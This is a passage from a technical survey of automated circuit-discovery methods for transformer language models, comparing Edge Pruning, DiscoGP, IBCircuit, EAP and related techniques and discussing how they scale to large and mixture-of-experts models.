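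Li and Janson get a similar effect from the penalty. To a fixed penalty per edge, they add a term for each component that rises steeply with its first few edges and then levels off. An edge between two components that already have many edges therefore adds less to the penalty than one that brings in a new component. They argue that circuits with fewer components will be easier to combine into an account of the whole model, though they acknowledge that a larger circuit with fewer edges per component might be easier to read on its own.

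For GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning trains for 3,000 steps with 32 prompts per step. The target rises linearly from 0 over the first 2,500 steps and then stays constant. Bhaskar and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, because it made the optimisation too noisy.

The final step is to round each mask value to 0 or 1. The program averages all the mask values, treats this average as the share of edges to keep, and searches for the threshold that keeps that share. If five masks are 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the average is 0.6, so it keeps three of the five edges. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would also work, but it could keep a different share. The thresholds the program found were usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Some surviving edges may no longer lie on any path from input to output, and DiscoGP removes these with a simple graph search.

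### Results on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC, the greedy search that removes one edge at a time, and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023. EAP estimates the effect of replacing an edge by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the loss. It scores every edge at once and keeps those with the highest scores as the circuit. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activation, and it doesn't account for whether other edges are present.

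They used 30 IOI templates and circuits that keep about 3.4% of the edges, or roughly 1,100. The divergences are from the full model, so lower is better:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 18,783 s | 0.88 in 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 s | 3.66 in 43 s | 3.78 in 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 2,756 s | 0.22 in 2,931 s | 0.20 in 3,042 s |

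Guessing between the two names at random would score about 0.69, and ACDC and EAP both do worse than that here. EAP is over 100 times faster than Edge Pruning on 200 prompts, but its circuits don't improve with more prompts. Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with more prompts because the number of training steps is fixed. When 100,000 prompts are available, it uses at most 96,000.

The comparison slightly favours Edge Pruning, because its training minimises the same divergence that the table reports. But its circuits also had larger logit differences than the other methods' circuits. On IOI, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% of edges removed matched an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed on both measures, although the ACDC circuit had 2.65 times as many edges.

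Edge Pruning's advantage depended on the task. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested IOI with a single template, the task about years, and a task where the model continues "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, the three methods were about equally faithful at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was only slightly better at high sparsity. The researchers suspect that simple approximations are good enough when the sentences or the possible answers hardly vary.

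Edge Pruning was also no better than ACDC overall at finding the components that people had found by hand. It did slightly better on IOI and slightly worse on the task about years. Circuits found by hand are imperfect, so this isn't strong evidence against Edge Pruning. But the large gap in the table is in how well the circuits reproduce the output, so it doesn't show that Edge Pruning is much better at finding the components people would recognise.

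### DiscoGP: weights and edges, with zeros as replacements

DiscoGP sets every weight and edge it removes to zero. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The faithfulness part rewards the circuit for giving high probability to the full model's top answer. The completeness part rewards the model *without* the circuit for giving every candidate answer the same probability. The last part is the average probability that a mask is 1, computed separately for weights and edges. Edge Pruning has no equivalent of the completeness part.

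Yu and colleagues report these results on IOI, with zeros as replacement values for every method:

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight masks only | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |

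Masking weights alone isn't enough to find a circuit. In the first row, the mask removes over 98% of the weights, but the removed weights are spread across the whole model, so every edge remains and the diagram is no simpler. Masking both weights and edges removes most of each. It also involves far more settings, which increases the risk that the mask learns the task itself.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the last row that ACDC's circuits can't really do the task. But ACDC searches for edges with contrast activations as replacements, so testing its circuits with zeros removes things the search wasn't designed to find. They defend zeros by arguing that other replacements leave too much information in. On IOI, the activations on original and contrast prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. This is a good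 reason to doubt that a circuit found with contrast activations works by itself, but not to doubt that it explains the choice between the names, because a contrast prompt is supposed to leave everything else in place.

The same issue affects DiscoGP's results. Its edge circuit for IOI includes every MLP layer and more early-layer heads than the hand-made circuit. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that earlier work missed important parts. But some of these parts may do nothing specific to the task and only supply the constant input that later components need. Average or contrast activations would have supplied that input without these parts being in the circuit.

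Another weakness is that the faithfulness part of the loss is lowest when the circuit gives the top answer a probability of 1, even if the full model gives it a lower probability. DiscoGP's mask can therefore drop components such as the negative name movers, just as a mask trained on correct answers can.

### IBCircuit: noise in place of removal

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, don't remove anything during training. They mix each activation $h_i$ with random noise:

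$$\hat h_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

The noise has the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of that activation over the current batch of prompts, so it has a typical size but contains no information about the current prompt. The trainable weight $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1. For edges, the same formula applies to each term in a component's input. Training needs no contrast prompts, although Bian and colleagues use them to test the finished circuits.

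The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little information as possible while still being able to predict the output. By the derivation in the paper's appendix, a single activation that lies $d_i$ standard deviations from its mean costs

$$\tfrac12\Big[(1-\lambda_i)^2+\lambda_i^2 d_i^2-1\Big]-\log(1-\lambda_i)$$

For $d_i=1$, the cost is 0 at $\lambda_i=0$, 0.44 at 0.5 and 2.21 at 0.9. It goes to infinity as $\lambda_i$ approaches 1. No part can therefore stay completely clean, and the method makes its final choice by ranking the parts and keeping the top $k$. (The paper also prints a condensed formula for the total cost, but it takes the logarithm of a negative number. Anyone implementing the method should start from the expression above or from the published code.)

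On IOI, IBCircuit found more of the heads in the hand-made circuit than ACDC or older mask methods. Its edge circuits were better than those of ACDC and EAP on both IOI and the task about years. But when masking whole heads on the years task, it did worse than ACDC at small circuit sizes. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder for their method because the task has many right answers.

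They also replaced their noise weights with hard concrete masks on the task about years. They conclude that noise weights work better for circuits with more than about 45 heads, and that the comparison doesn't matter for smaller circuits because those were too far from the full model.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson keep the yes-or-no choice but change how often the mask is fractional. Each edge has a number $\theta$, the estimated probability that it belongs in the circuit. At each step, the mask value $z$ is

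- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability $w=\theta(1-\theta)$;
- exactly 1, with probability $\theta-w/2$;
- exactly 0, with probability $1-\theta-w/2$.

An undecided edge with $\theta=0.5$ takes a fractional value 25% of the time, and an edge with $\theta=0.9$ does so 9% of the time. Most edges are therefore fully on or fully off in any given run, so the model is close to a state that the final circuit could be in.

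Only the fractional draws are used to estimate how an edge affects the loss. This sounds wasteful, but there is a good reason for it. If everything else stays fixed, the average slope of the loss between $z=0$ and $z=1$ is

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,dz=\mathcal{L}(z=1)-\mathcal{L}(z=0)$$

which is exactly the effect of keeping the edge rather than ablating it. Random points between 0 and 1 therefore give a fair estimate of this effect, even when the loss is far from a straight line. EAP measures the slope at one point and hopes that it is the same everywhere.

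With contrast activations on IOI, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit with a divergence of 0.22 and 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality. The method also beat hard concrete masks over edges at every circuit size, on IOI and on the task about years, with all four kinds of replacement value that Li and Janson tried. Like hard concrete masks, it can train optimal constants along with the mask, which ACDC and EAP can't do because the best constants change with every candidate circuit.

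This makes uniform gradient sampling look like the best choice for small models, but the evidence is limited. The hard concrete masks in this comparison were Li and Janson's own adaptation, not Edge Pruning. Bhaskar, Yu, Bian and Li and their colleagues all compare their methods with ACDC, but not with one another's. The divergences of 0.22 and 0.25 come from different prompts, so we can't use them to rank the methods either.

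### How training goes wrong

*Masks stay between 0 and 1.* A histogram of the mask values without noise shows this immediately. Louizos and colleagues compute these values as

$$\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;\sigma(\log\alpha)(r-l)+l)\big)$$

which is exactly 0 or 1 only when $\log\alpha$ is below −2.4 or above 2.4. A healthy histogram has two tall peaks at the ends and little in between. The strength of the noise matters here. At $\log\alpha=0$, the version of Louizos and colleagues with $\beta=0.5$ makes roughly half of all draws exactly 0 or 1. In the formula printed for Edge Pruning, only about 5% are. An undecided edge is then nearly always partly open during training, so the training loss contains little information about what would happen if it were fully open or closed.

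*The score drops on rounding.* If ten edges each have a mask of 0.3, they may deliver enough signal together. Their average is 0.3, so rounding keeps three of them, and the choice is arbitrary because they are tied. If the edges carry different information, the circuit loses seven tenths of it. Comparing the divergence on validation prompts just before and just after rounding reveals this problem. A large jump means that the training loss, which was measured with fractional masks, doesn't describe the rounded circuit, so only the score after rounding should count. Training for longer after the target has stopped rising, as Edge Pruning does for its last 500 steps, can help by giving undecided masks time to move towards zero or one. Straight-through masks should suffer less because the model only ever runs with zeros and ones, but whether an edge with $\sigma(\ell)$ near 0.5 is kept is still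 largely a matter of chance.

*Training never reaches the target sparsity.* Plotting the actual sparsity against the target shows this well before the end of the run. Besides adding component masks, Bhaskar and colleagues set the target $t$ higher than the sparsity they want. Their runs usually ended slightly below $t$, so they recommend values above 1 and used up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small. A target above 1 can't be reached, so it only keeps pushing training toward higher sparsity. The final density then depends on the learning rates and the number of steps as well as on $t$, and a study should report the density it reached.

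*The result depends on the penalty schedule.* If the penalty rises too fast, training removes edges before it has identified which ones matter, and they rarely return. At $\log\alpha=-6$, only about one draw in 220 gives a mask above zero. In the others, the edge does not affect the output, so the divergence provides no gradient to reopen it, while the penalty keeps lowering its $\log\alpha$. Raising the target slowly gives useful edges time to move away from such low values.

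Even for a tiny three-layer network that reverses lists, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to penalise too little or too much. They solved the problem by training for 6,000 steps and raising the target over the first 5,900, while 720 steps were enough for another small network. For GPT-2 small, they picked the component targets after a few pilot runs and expect a systematic search to do better. IBCircuit is also sensitive to the penalty, since a heavier one gives a sparser circuit that is further from the full model after the same number of steps.

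It is therefore worth training masks with several schedules and comparing them at equal density on the validation prompts. If a slower schedule gives a clearly better circuit of the same size, the faster one ended before the search was complete, and an edge's absence from its circuit is not evidence that the model doesn't use that edge.

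## Fitting the method to models with billions of parameters

Nearly all the mask results so far come from GPT-2 small, where one GPU trains an edge mask in under an hour. For a model a hundred times larger, the compute needed depends mostly on which parts we mask.

### Counting the parts

In GPT-2 small, each head reads the residual stream three times (for its query, key and value), while each MLP layer and the output read it once. A head in layer $l$, counting from 0, has $1+13l$ earlier components to read from: the starting vector, plus 12 heads and an MLP layer for each earlier layer. In total, the model has 32,491 connections, or edges. For other models, the total is roughly 1.5 times the square of the number of heads.

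The same count gives 3,877,661 edges for CodeLlama-13B. (Bhaskar and colleagues list 3,872,820 in their table, which is the total without the edges from the starting vector.)

| Parts | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 1,024 | 1,600 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 | 552,960 |
| Edges between heads and MLP layers | 32,491 | 1.6 million | 3.88 million |
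| Weights | 0.12 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
| Edges between single MLP neurons | 0.6 billion | 102 billion | 149 billion |

(Groups of four heads in Llama-3.1-8B share their keys and values. If we count each shared input once, the model has about 0.8 million edges.)

CodeLlama-13B has 11 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 15 times as many neurons, but more than 100 times as many weights and edges. A mask over the edges between individual neurons would need over ten times as many numbers as the model has weights.

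Masking coarser units takes less compute but shows less detail. A head mask doesn't show which later components use a head's output. An edge mask does, but it treats an MLP layer with 13,824 neurons as a single unit, so it can't show that only a few hundred of them matter. Weight masks are finer still, but that doesn't make them easier to interpret. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that a neuron stays active unless the mask removes every weight leading into it.

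### Memory for edge masks

An edge mask gives each component its own blend of earlier outputs, so the program has to keep all of those outputs apart. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP layer. With the starting vector, that makes 1,057 components, and each writes a vector of 4,096 numbers at every token position. For one prompt of 64 tokens, at 2 bytes per number, the outputs take

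$$1{,}057\times 64\times 4{,}096\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.55\ \text{GB}$$

The running sum in an ordinary transformer takes about 0.5 MB for one prompt, while this method needs 0.55 GB. The contrast prompt doubles that to 1.1 GB, so a batch of 32 prompts needs about 35 GB. Gradient descent also needs the blended activations, which add at least 26 GB for the batch unless the program recomputes them. If they are stored, the model's 16 GB of weights bring the total to at least 77 GB, which almost fills an 80 GB GPU.

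Actual memory use is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out temporary copies and all computation inside the components. For GPT-2 small, the stored outputs take about 2 GB at 4 bytes per number, but *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 33 GB for Edge Pruning on that model.

A mask over heads or neurons avoids most of this. It blends a component's output once and adds the result to the shared stream, so every later component can take the same sum as input.

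### Time for testing edges one by one

ACDC needs little memory but at least one forward pass for every edge. If each test on CodeLlama-13B took 0.1 seconds, 3.88 million tests would take about 4.5 days.

That is optimistic, because 0.1 seconds is only enough for a small batch of short prompts. With 200 prompts, ACDC averaged about 0.58 seconds per edge even on GPT-2 small. If each test takes 100 times as long on the larger model, the search takes the seven years estimated at the start. The tests also have to run in order, since each one depends on which edges the search has already removed. Extra GPUs can speed up a single test, but splitting the edges among them would require changing the algorithm.

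### Scoring edges with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces these millions of tests with the gradient estimate mentioned in the previous section:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and record the outputs $y_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ of every component $j$.
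2. Run one backward pass on the original prompt to get the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the input $x_i$ of every component $i$.
3. Score each edge by multiplying the two:

$$\text{score}(j\to i)=(\tilde y_j-y_j)^\top\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

Each edge's score estimates how much the loss would change if we replaced that edge alone. After three passes through the model, computing each of the 3.88 million scores takes only one dot product.

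The estimate fails when the slope at the original prompt is far from the average slope between the original and contrast prompts. Suppose an edge carries a signal of 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and the component that receives it outputs at most 1. Replacing the edge's signal changes the component's output by 1. But at a signal of 3 the component has already reached its limit, so the slope and the edge's score are both 0.

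EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts. With five steps, the signal in the example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the lowest value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. This is still too low, but the edge no longer looks useless. With 100 steps the score would be 0.99. More steps take more computation, since each one needs its own gradient. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend EAP-IG as the default and tested it on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They also describe EAP-GP, a variant that chooses a path between the prompts to avoid flat regions and takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

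More steps don't solve the other problem, which is that each edge is scored with all the others intact. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, both can score close to zero, and a circuit made from the top-scoring edges may contain neither. This may partly explain why EAP does well on one measure and badly on another. Syed and colleagues found that, averaged over tasks, it recovered the edges of reference circuits better than ACDC did, but in the IOI comparison in the previous section, its circuits matched the model's output far worse.

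These methods are already practical at around 8 billion parameters. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) used EAP-IG with five steps on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B to compare factual gender ("the woman is nice, isn't she") with stereotypes ("the nurse is nice, isn't she"). For each kind of prompt, Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped person fully recovered the model's behaviour when the prompt gave a pronoun instead. They then ablated the neurons most relevant to stereotyped predictions, and the models became much worse at factual gender too. An edge circuit alone couldn't have shown whether single neurons also mixed the two kinds of gender.

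### Screening edges before training the mask

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method like EAP before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They mask the edges with the lowest EAP scores and use the rescaled scores as starting values for $\log\alpha$, the trainable numbers behind the mask. Edge Pruning then trains from there. These are their results for GPT-2 small on IOI, with about 94% of edges removed:

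| Method | Time | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 3.13 | not reported |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 1,579 s | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The screen cut the time by 46% with almost no loss of quality. It has to be lenient, because at high sparsity EAP alone dropped some of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads matter because they work together, and their individual scores are low. Gu and colleagues set a very low threshold for the screen, and it kept all four.

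They tested only one task on one small model, and they didn't tune the threshold. They also don't report memory use, which may be the bigger obstacle in a large model. The program has to store a component's output as long as at least one surviving edge uses it. A screen that removes 90% of the edges could therefore leave nearly every component in place and save very little memory.

### Masking blocks, heads and neurons together

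Haider and colleagues mask components instead of edges, and they train masks at several levels at once: whole attention and MLP blocks, heads, and the neurons inside them. Each level has its own penalty. Masking a block removes everything inside it, so training can discard large useless regions while the neuron masks elsewhere are still changing. As in Edge Pruning, the masks blend activations from the original and contrast prompts. The method needs between a third and an eleventh of the GPU memory of earlier methods, and it ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

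The detailed comparison with Edge Pruning is on GPT-2 small. On IOI, the mask removed half of the MLP blocks, 76% of the heads and 74% of the neurons in the MLPs' first layers. Edge Pruning removed 43% of the heads and no MLP blocks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Edge Pruning tries to remove connections, and a component stays in its circuit if even one of its connections survives.

The smaller circuits also match the model less well. Their KL divergence from the full model on IOI was 0.466, against 0.169 for Edge Pruning, and on the pronoun task it was 0.337 against 0.070. The two were close only on the task about years (0.048 and 0.044). The smaller IOI circuit had a logit difference of 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning. The loss that Haider and colleagues use includes a term that rewards a gap between the right and wrong answers, so training may have favoured components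 that help with the task and dropped ones that hurt performance. This is a reason to consider leaving that term out when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, including its errors.

The main drawback is that the result lists components without showing how they connect. If a circuit keeps heads in layers 5 and 9, we don't know whether the layer 9 head uses the layer 5 head's output. One way to find out would be to train an edge mask on only the surviving components. If 100 of 1,057 components survive, there are about 90% fewer outputs to store. However, the edge mask can't restore a component that the coarser mask removed by mistake.

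### More GPUs and fewer bits

Bhaskar and colleagues kept all the edges of CodeLlama-13B and split the model across 32 GPUs, which exchanged slices as needed. To save memory, they used 2-byte numbers and recomputed activations during the backward pass. Each run took 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, roughly 1,500 times as many as a typical run on GPT-2 small.

Shortening the training to save money seems to work badly. When Wang, Yang and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts, the divergence was 0.23 after 3,000 steps, 0.46 after 1,600 and 2.38 after 800.

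PAHQ speeds up ACDC by storing most numbers with fewer bits, but storing all of them this way ruins the search. Its 8-bit format has three bits for a number's digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only even numbers. If an edge adds 0.5 to a value of 16 in the residual stream, the result rounds back to 16 and the edge appears to have no effect. With plain 8-bit numbers, ACDC's score for recovering the IOI reference circuit fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

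ACDC tests one edge at a time, so only the head at the start of that edge needs full precision. PAHQ keeps that head at 32 bits, runs the other heads at 8 bits and uses 16 bits for everything outside the attention heads. It loads that head's 32-bit weights while the 8-bit computation runs, so the GPU rarely has to wait. On GPT-2 small, this cut search time from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.2 GB to 4.2 GB. The recovery score was 0.96.

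PAHQ also ran on GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and its circuit there had a divergence of 0.88, against 3.92 for EAP. But it still has to test every edge, so a fivefold speedup would only cut seven years to about 17 months. Wang and colleagues say that PAHQ doesn't solve the problem for today's largest models. PAHQ would also do little for EAP or for trained masks, which deal with many edges at once and would need high precision for all of them. On GPT-2 small, it is a reasonable choice when memory is short. It used 5 GB and took 22 minutes, while Edge Pruning used 33 GB and took about three and a half hours on the same GPU. However, PAHQ's divergence was higher, at 0.83 compared with roughly 0.2 for Edge Pruning.

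### Regression on recorded activations

CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, doesn't intervene on the model at all. It records activations on many prompts, then tries to predict each recorded value as a weighted sum of values from earlier layers:

$$\hat A=\arg\min_A\;\lVert X-A^\top X\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

Each column of $X$ holds the recorded activations for one prompt, and $A$ may only link earlier layers to later ones. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights in $A$ to zero, and the nonzero weights count as edges. The method takes one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes.

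The study tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, using 16 synthetic cases and an IOI case. It counted the edges that each method wrongly added or missed:

| Method | Average errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

Most of CircuitLasso's errors (81%) were missed edges. A nonlinear version reduced the average number of errors to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long, which made it slower than EAP-IG in most cases.

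CircuitLasso is fast, but it can link two components that rise and fall together without either affecting the other. On GPT-2 small, it linked a direction for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. Recorded activations alone aren't enough to tell whether changing one direction affects the other, but an intervention could test this. According to the study, masks optimise faithfulness directly and CircuitLasso has no comparable guarantee. The study leaves a comparison of the two methods to future work.

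CircuitLasso can also require a lot of computation. With two recording points in each of 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each point, $A$ would have about 34 billion entries, four times as many as the model has weights. CircuitLasso saves the most computation when we record only a few places. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds to find directions related to gender bias, while an intervention-based method took 908 seconds, but this experiment ranked directions at a single layer and didn't trace a circuit through the model. CircuitLasso would therefore be a poor basis for the final circuit, though it could suggest candidates for a mask.

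### The CodeLlama-13B study

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses the same mechanism when it follows an instruction as when it learns a task from examples in the prompt. The task was to decide whether expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" are true or false. Each expression had three to six "True" or "False" values and up to three levels of brackets. They prompted the model with either an instruction or three solved examples.

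They generated 3,840 expressions for training, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing, and trained a separate edge mask for each prompt style. Each run took 6,000 steps with a batch size of 1, and prompts had at most 64 or 72 tokens. The target sparsity rose to 1.2 over the first 5,500 steps. They also gave the component masks their own sparsity term because this produced sparser circuits in trials on a smaller Llama model.

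"Match" in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Match, instruction | Match, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
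| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

The circuits keep 0.03% and 0.04% of the edges. Each comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own prompt style, but gives a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.25, so the scores probably come from 400 prompts rather than the full test set. That would give each accuracy a sampling error of about two points.

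The two circuits share 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the smaller circuit and 44.6% of the larger one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share less than one edge on average. But random edges are a weak control, because circuits for unrelated tasks may also share edges that read the prompt or write the answer. A circuit for a different task with the same true-or-false answers would have been a better one.

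The transfer results are more informative. The circuit found with the instruction still gets 74.5% right on prompts with examples, and the circuit found with examples gets 75.75% right on prompts with the instruction. Guessing would score about 50% if true and false answers were equally common. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism explains much of the behaviour in both styles. This seems right, but the shared edges are only part of the explanation, because on prompts with examples they alone score 19 points below the circuit found with examples.

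They also looked at two heads in the circuit found with examples. Head 16 in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token just before it. Head 24 in layer 10 attends from the next value back to the operator and reads what the earlier head wrote there. Together, these heads could combine the two sides of an expression. The pattern remains when the left side is a long bracketed expression, so the researchers speculate that the model guesses the value of the left side first and checks it later. They didn't test this with interventions.

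The checks on CodeLlama-13B were therefore accuracy, agreement with the model, overlap and transfer between prompt styles. Bhaskar and colleagues ran two more checks only on GPT-2 small. They repeated training with 12 random seeds, and they compared the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with the effect of removing it from the model. At larger scales, the compute needed to train a mask also limits how thoroughly anyone can test it. Twelve runs on CodeLlama-13B would have taken over 13,000 GPU-hours, and the team estimates that the whole project used about 5,000.

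### The largest model with a trained mask

CodeLlama-13B appears to be the largest model with a published edge mask, but head masks have been trained on larger models. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) trains a mask over all 5,120 attention heads of Llama-70B to find heads that pick out list items meeting some condition, such as being a fruit. Training searches for a small set of heads that together carry the condition from one prompt to another when researchers swap the heads' queries.

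The study compared three ways of choosing 79 heads. One ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the right items, another ranked them by the effect of swapping each head alone, and the third used the trained mask. The heads chosen with the mask had the largest combined effect. This is good evidence that choosing parts jointly still helps at 70 billion parameters. However, the mask needs only 5,120 numbers and covers only the heads' queries. It doesn't show how the heads connect or what the MLP layers do.

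### Long outputs and mixture-of-experts models

The memory for an edge mask grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The 0.55 GB for a 64-token prompt becomes 35 GB for a single text of 4,096 tokens, or 71 GB with a contrast text of the same length. Scoring only a few tokens, such as an invented date, still requires this memory if the mask applies at every position, because those tokens can attend to all earlier positions.

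We could save memory by letting the full model process most of the text and applying the mask only to the last few positions. But the earlier positions would then supply information that the circuit didn't compute. The result would explain how the model uses that information in those last positions, but not where it came from.

Many of the newest models also use a mixture-of-experts structure, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on one public leaderboard all had this structure. CodeLlama-13B and the Llama models above are dense, which means every token passes through every part.

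Experts add many components to a model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each. If we count each expert as a component, the model has about 41 million edges, ten times as many as CodeLlama-13B, although it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

A single expert may also be the wrong unit to mask. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* finds that experts respond to unrelated concepts, while the sequence of experts a token passes through is easier to interpret. For example, colons with different grammatical roles took different paths. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) finds clear meanings in individual experts, but the experts it studies are much simpler than usual, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If the first result holds for large models, a mask over experts has the same problem as a mask over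 neurons that respond to several concepts.

Routing also complicates the use of contrast prompts. In the models studied in *Geometric Routing*, 86% of the experts used for a token changed when its context changed. An expert that is active on the original prompt may therefore be inactive on the contrast prompt, leaving no activation to use as a replacement. And because the router takes the residual stream as input, masking an early head can send a token to different experts in later layers. This switch is abrupt, so the gradient is a poor predictor of it.

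The new route might work better than the usual one. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, kept four such models fixed and tried alternative routes that used the same amount of computation. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in difficult reasoning, they consistently found routes that gave the correct next token a higher probability than the router's choice did. A mask that can change the routing could find such a route and produce a circuit that works well but that the model never uses.

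The simplest safeguard is to record which experts the full model uses on the original prompt and force the masked model to use the same ones. The search can then leave out the unused experts, which also saves memory. However, the circuit no longer explains why the model selected those experts, and for some behaviours that selection may be most of the mechanism.

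## Masking directions instead of neurons

A mask over single neurons can't isolate a quantity that a model stores along a direction. To isolate it, one can rotate the activation space so that the quantity has its own coordinate, and then mask coordinates instead of neurons.

### A rotation followed by a mask

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers use their sum for one purpose and their difference for another. The activations are (2, 0) on one prompt, the base, and (0, 4) on another, the source. We want to replace the base's sum with the source's sum and keep the base's difference.

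| Copied from the source | Result | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (2, 4) | 6 | −2 |
| Both neurons | (0, 4) | 4 | −4 |
| Coordinate along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |

Only the last row does what we want. With $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the base has the coordinate $\sqrt2$ along $v$ and the source has $2\sqrt2$. We move the base along $v$ by the difference:

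$$h'=h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v=(2,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(3,1)$$

To swap several coordinates at once, we multiply by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns the axes without changing lengths or angles, apply a mask $m$, and turn the axes back:

$$h'=R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\circ Rh_b+m\circ Rh_s\big]$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A mask value of 1 means the coordinate comes from the source. This reverses the convention for circuit masks, where 1 keeps the original.

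*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network in which the result depends on the choice of axes. The network computes "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20°. The output is the sum of the two hidden neurons minus 1.8, and a positive value counts as "true".

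The network represents the two inputs separately, but not in separate neurons. We can test whether neuron 1 holds the first input using the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If neuron 1 held it, copying that neuron's value from the source to the base would change the answer from false to true. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false. If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20°, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and copying that coordinate instead gives 0.08, which is true.

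### Distributed alignment search

In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Write down an algorithm that could produce the behaviour, and pick one of its intermediate variables.
2. Take a base prompt and a source prompt. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
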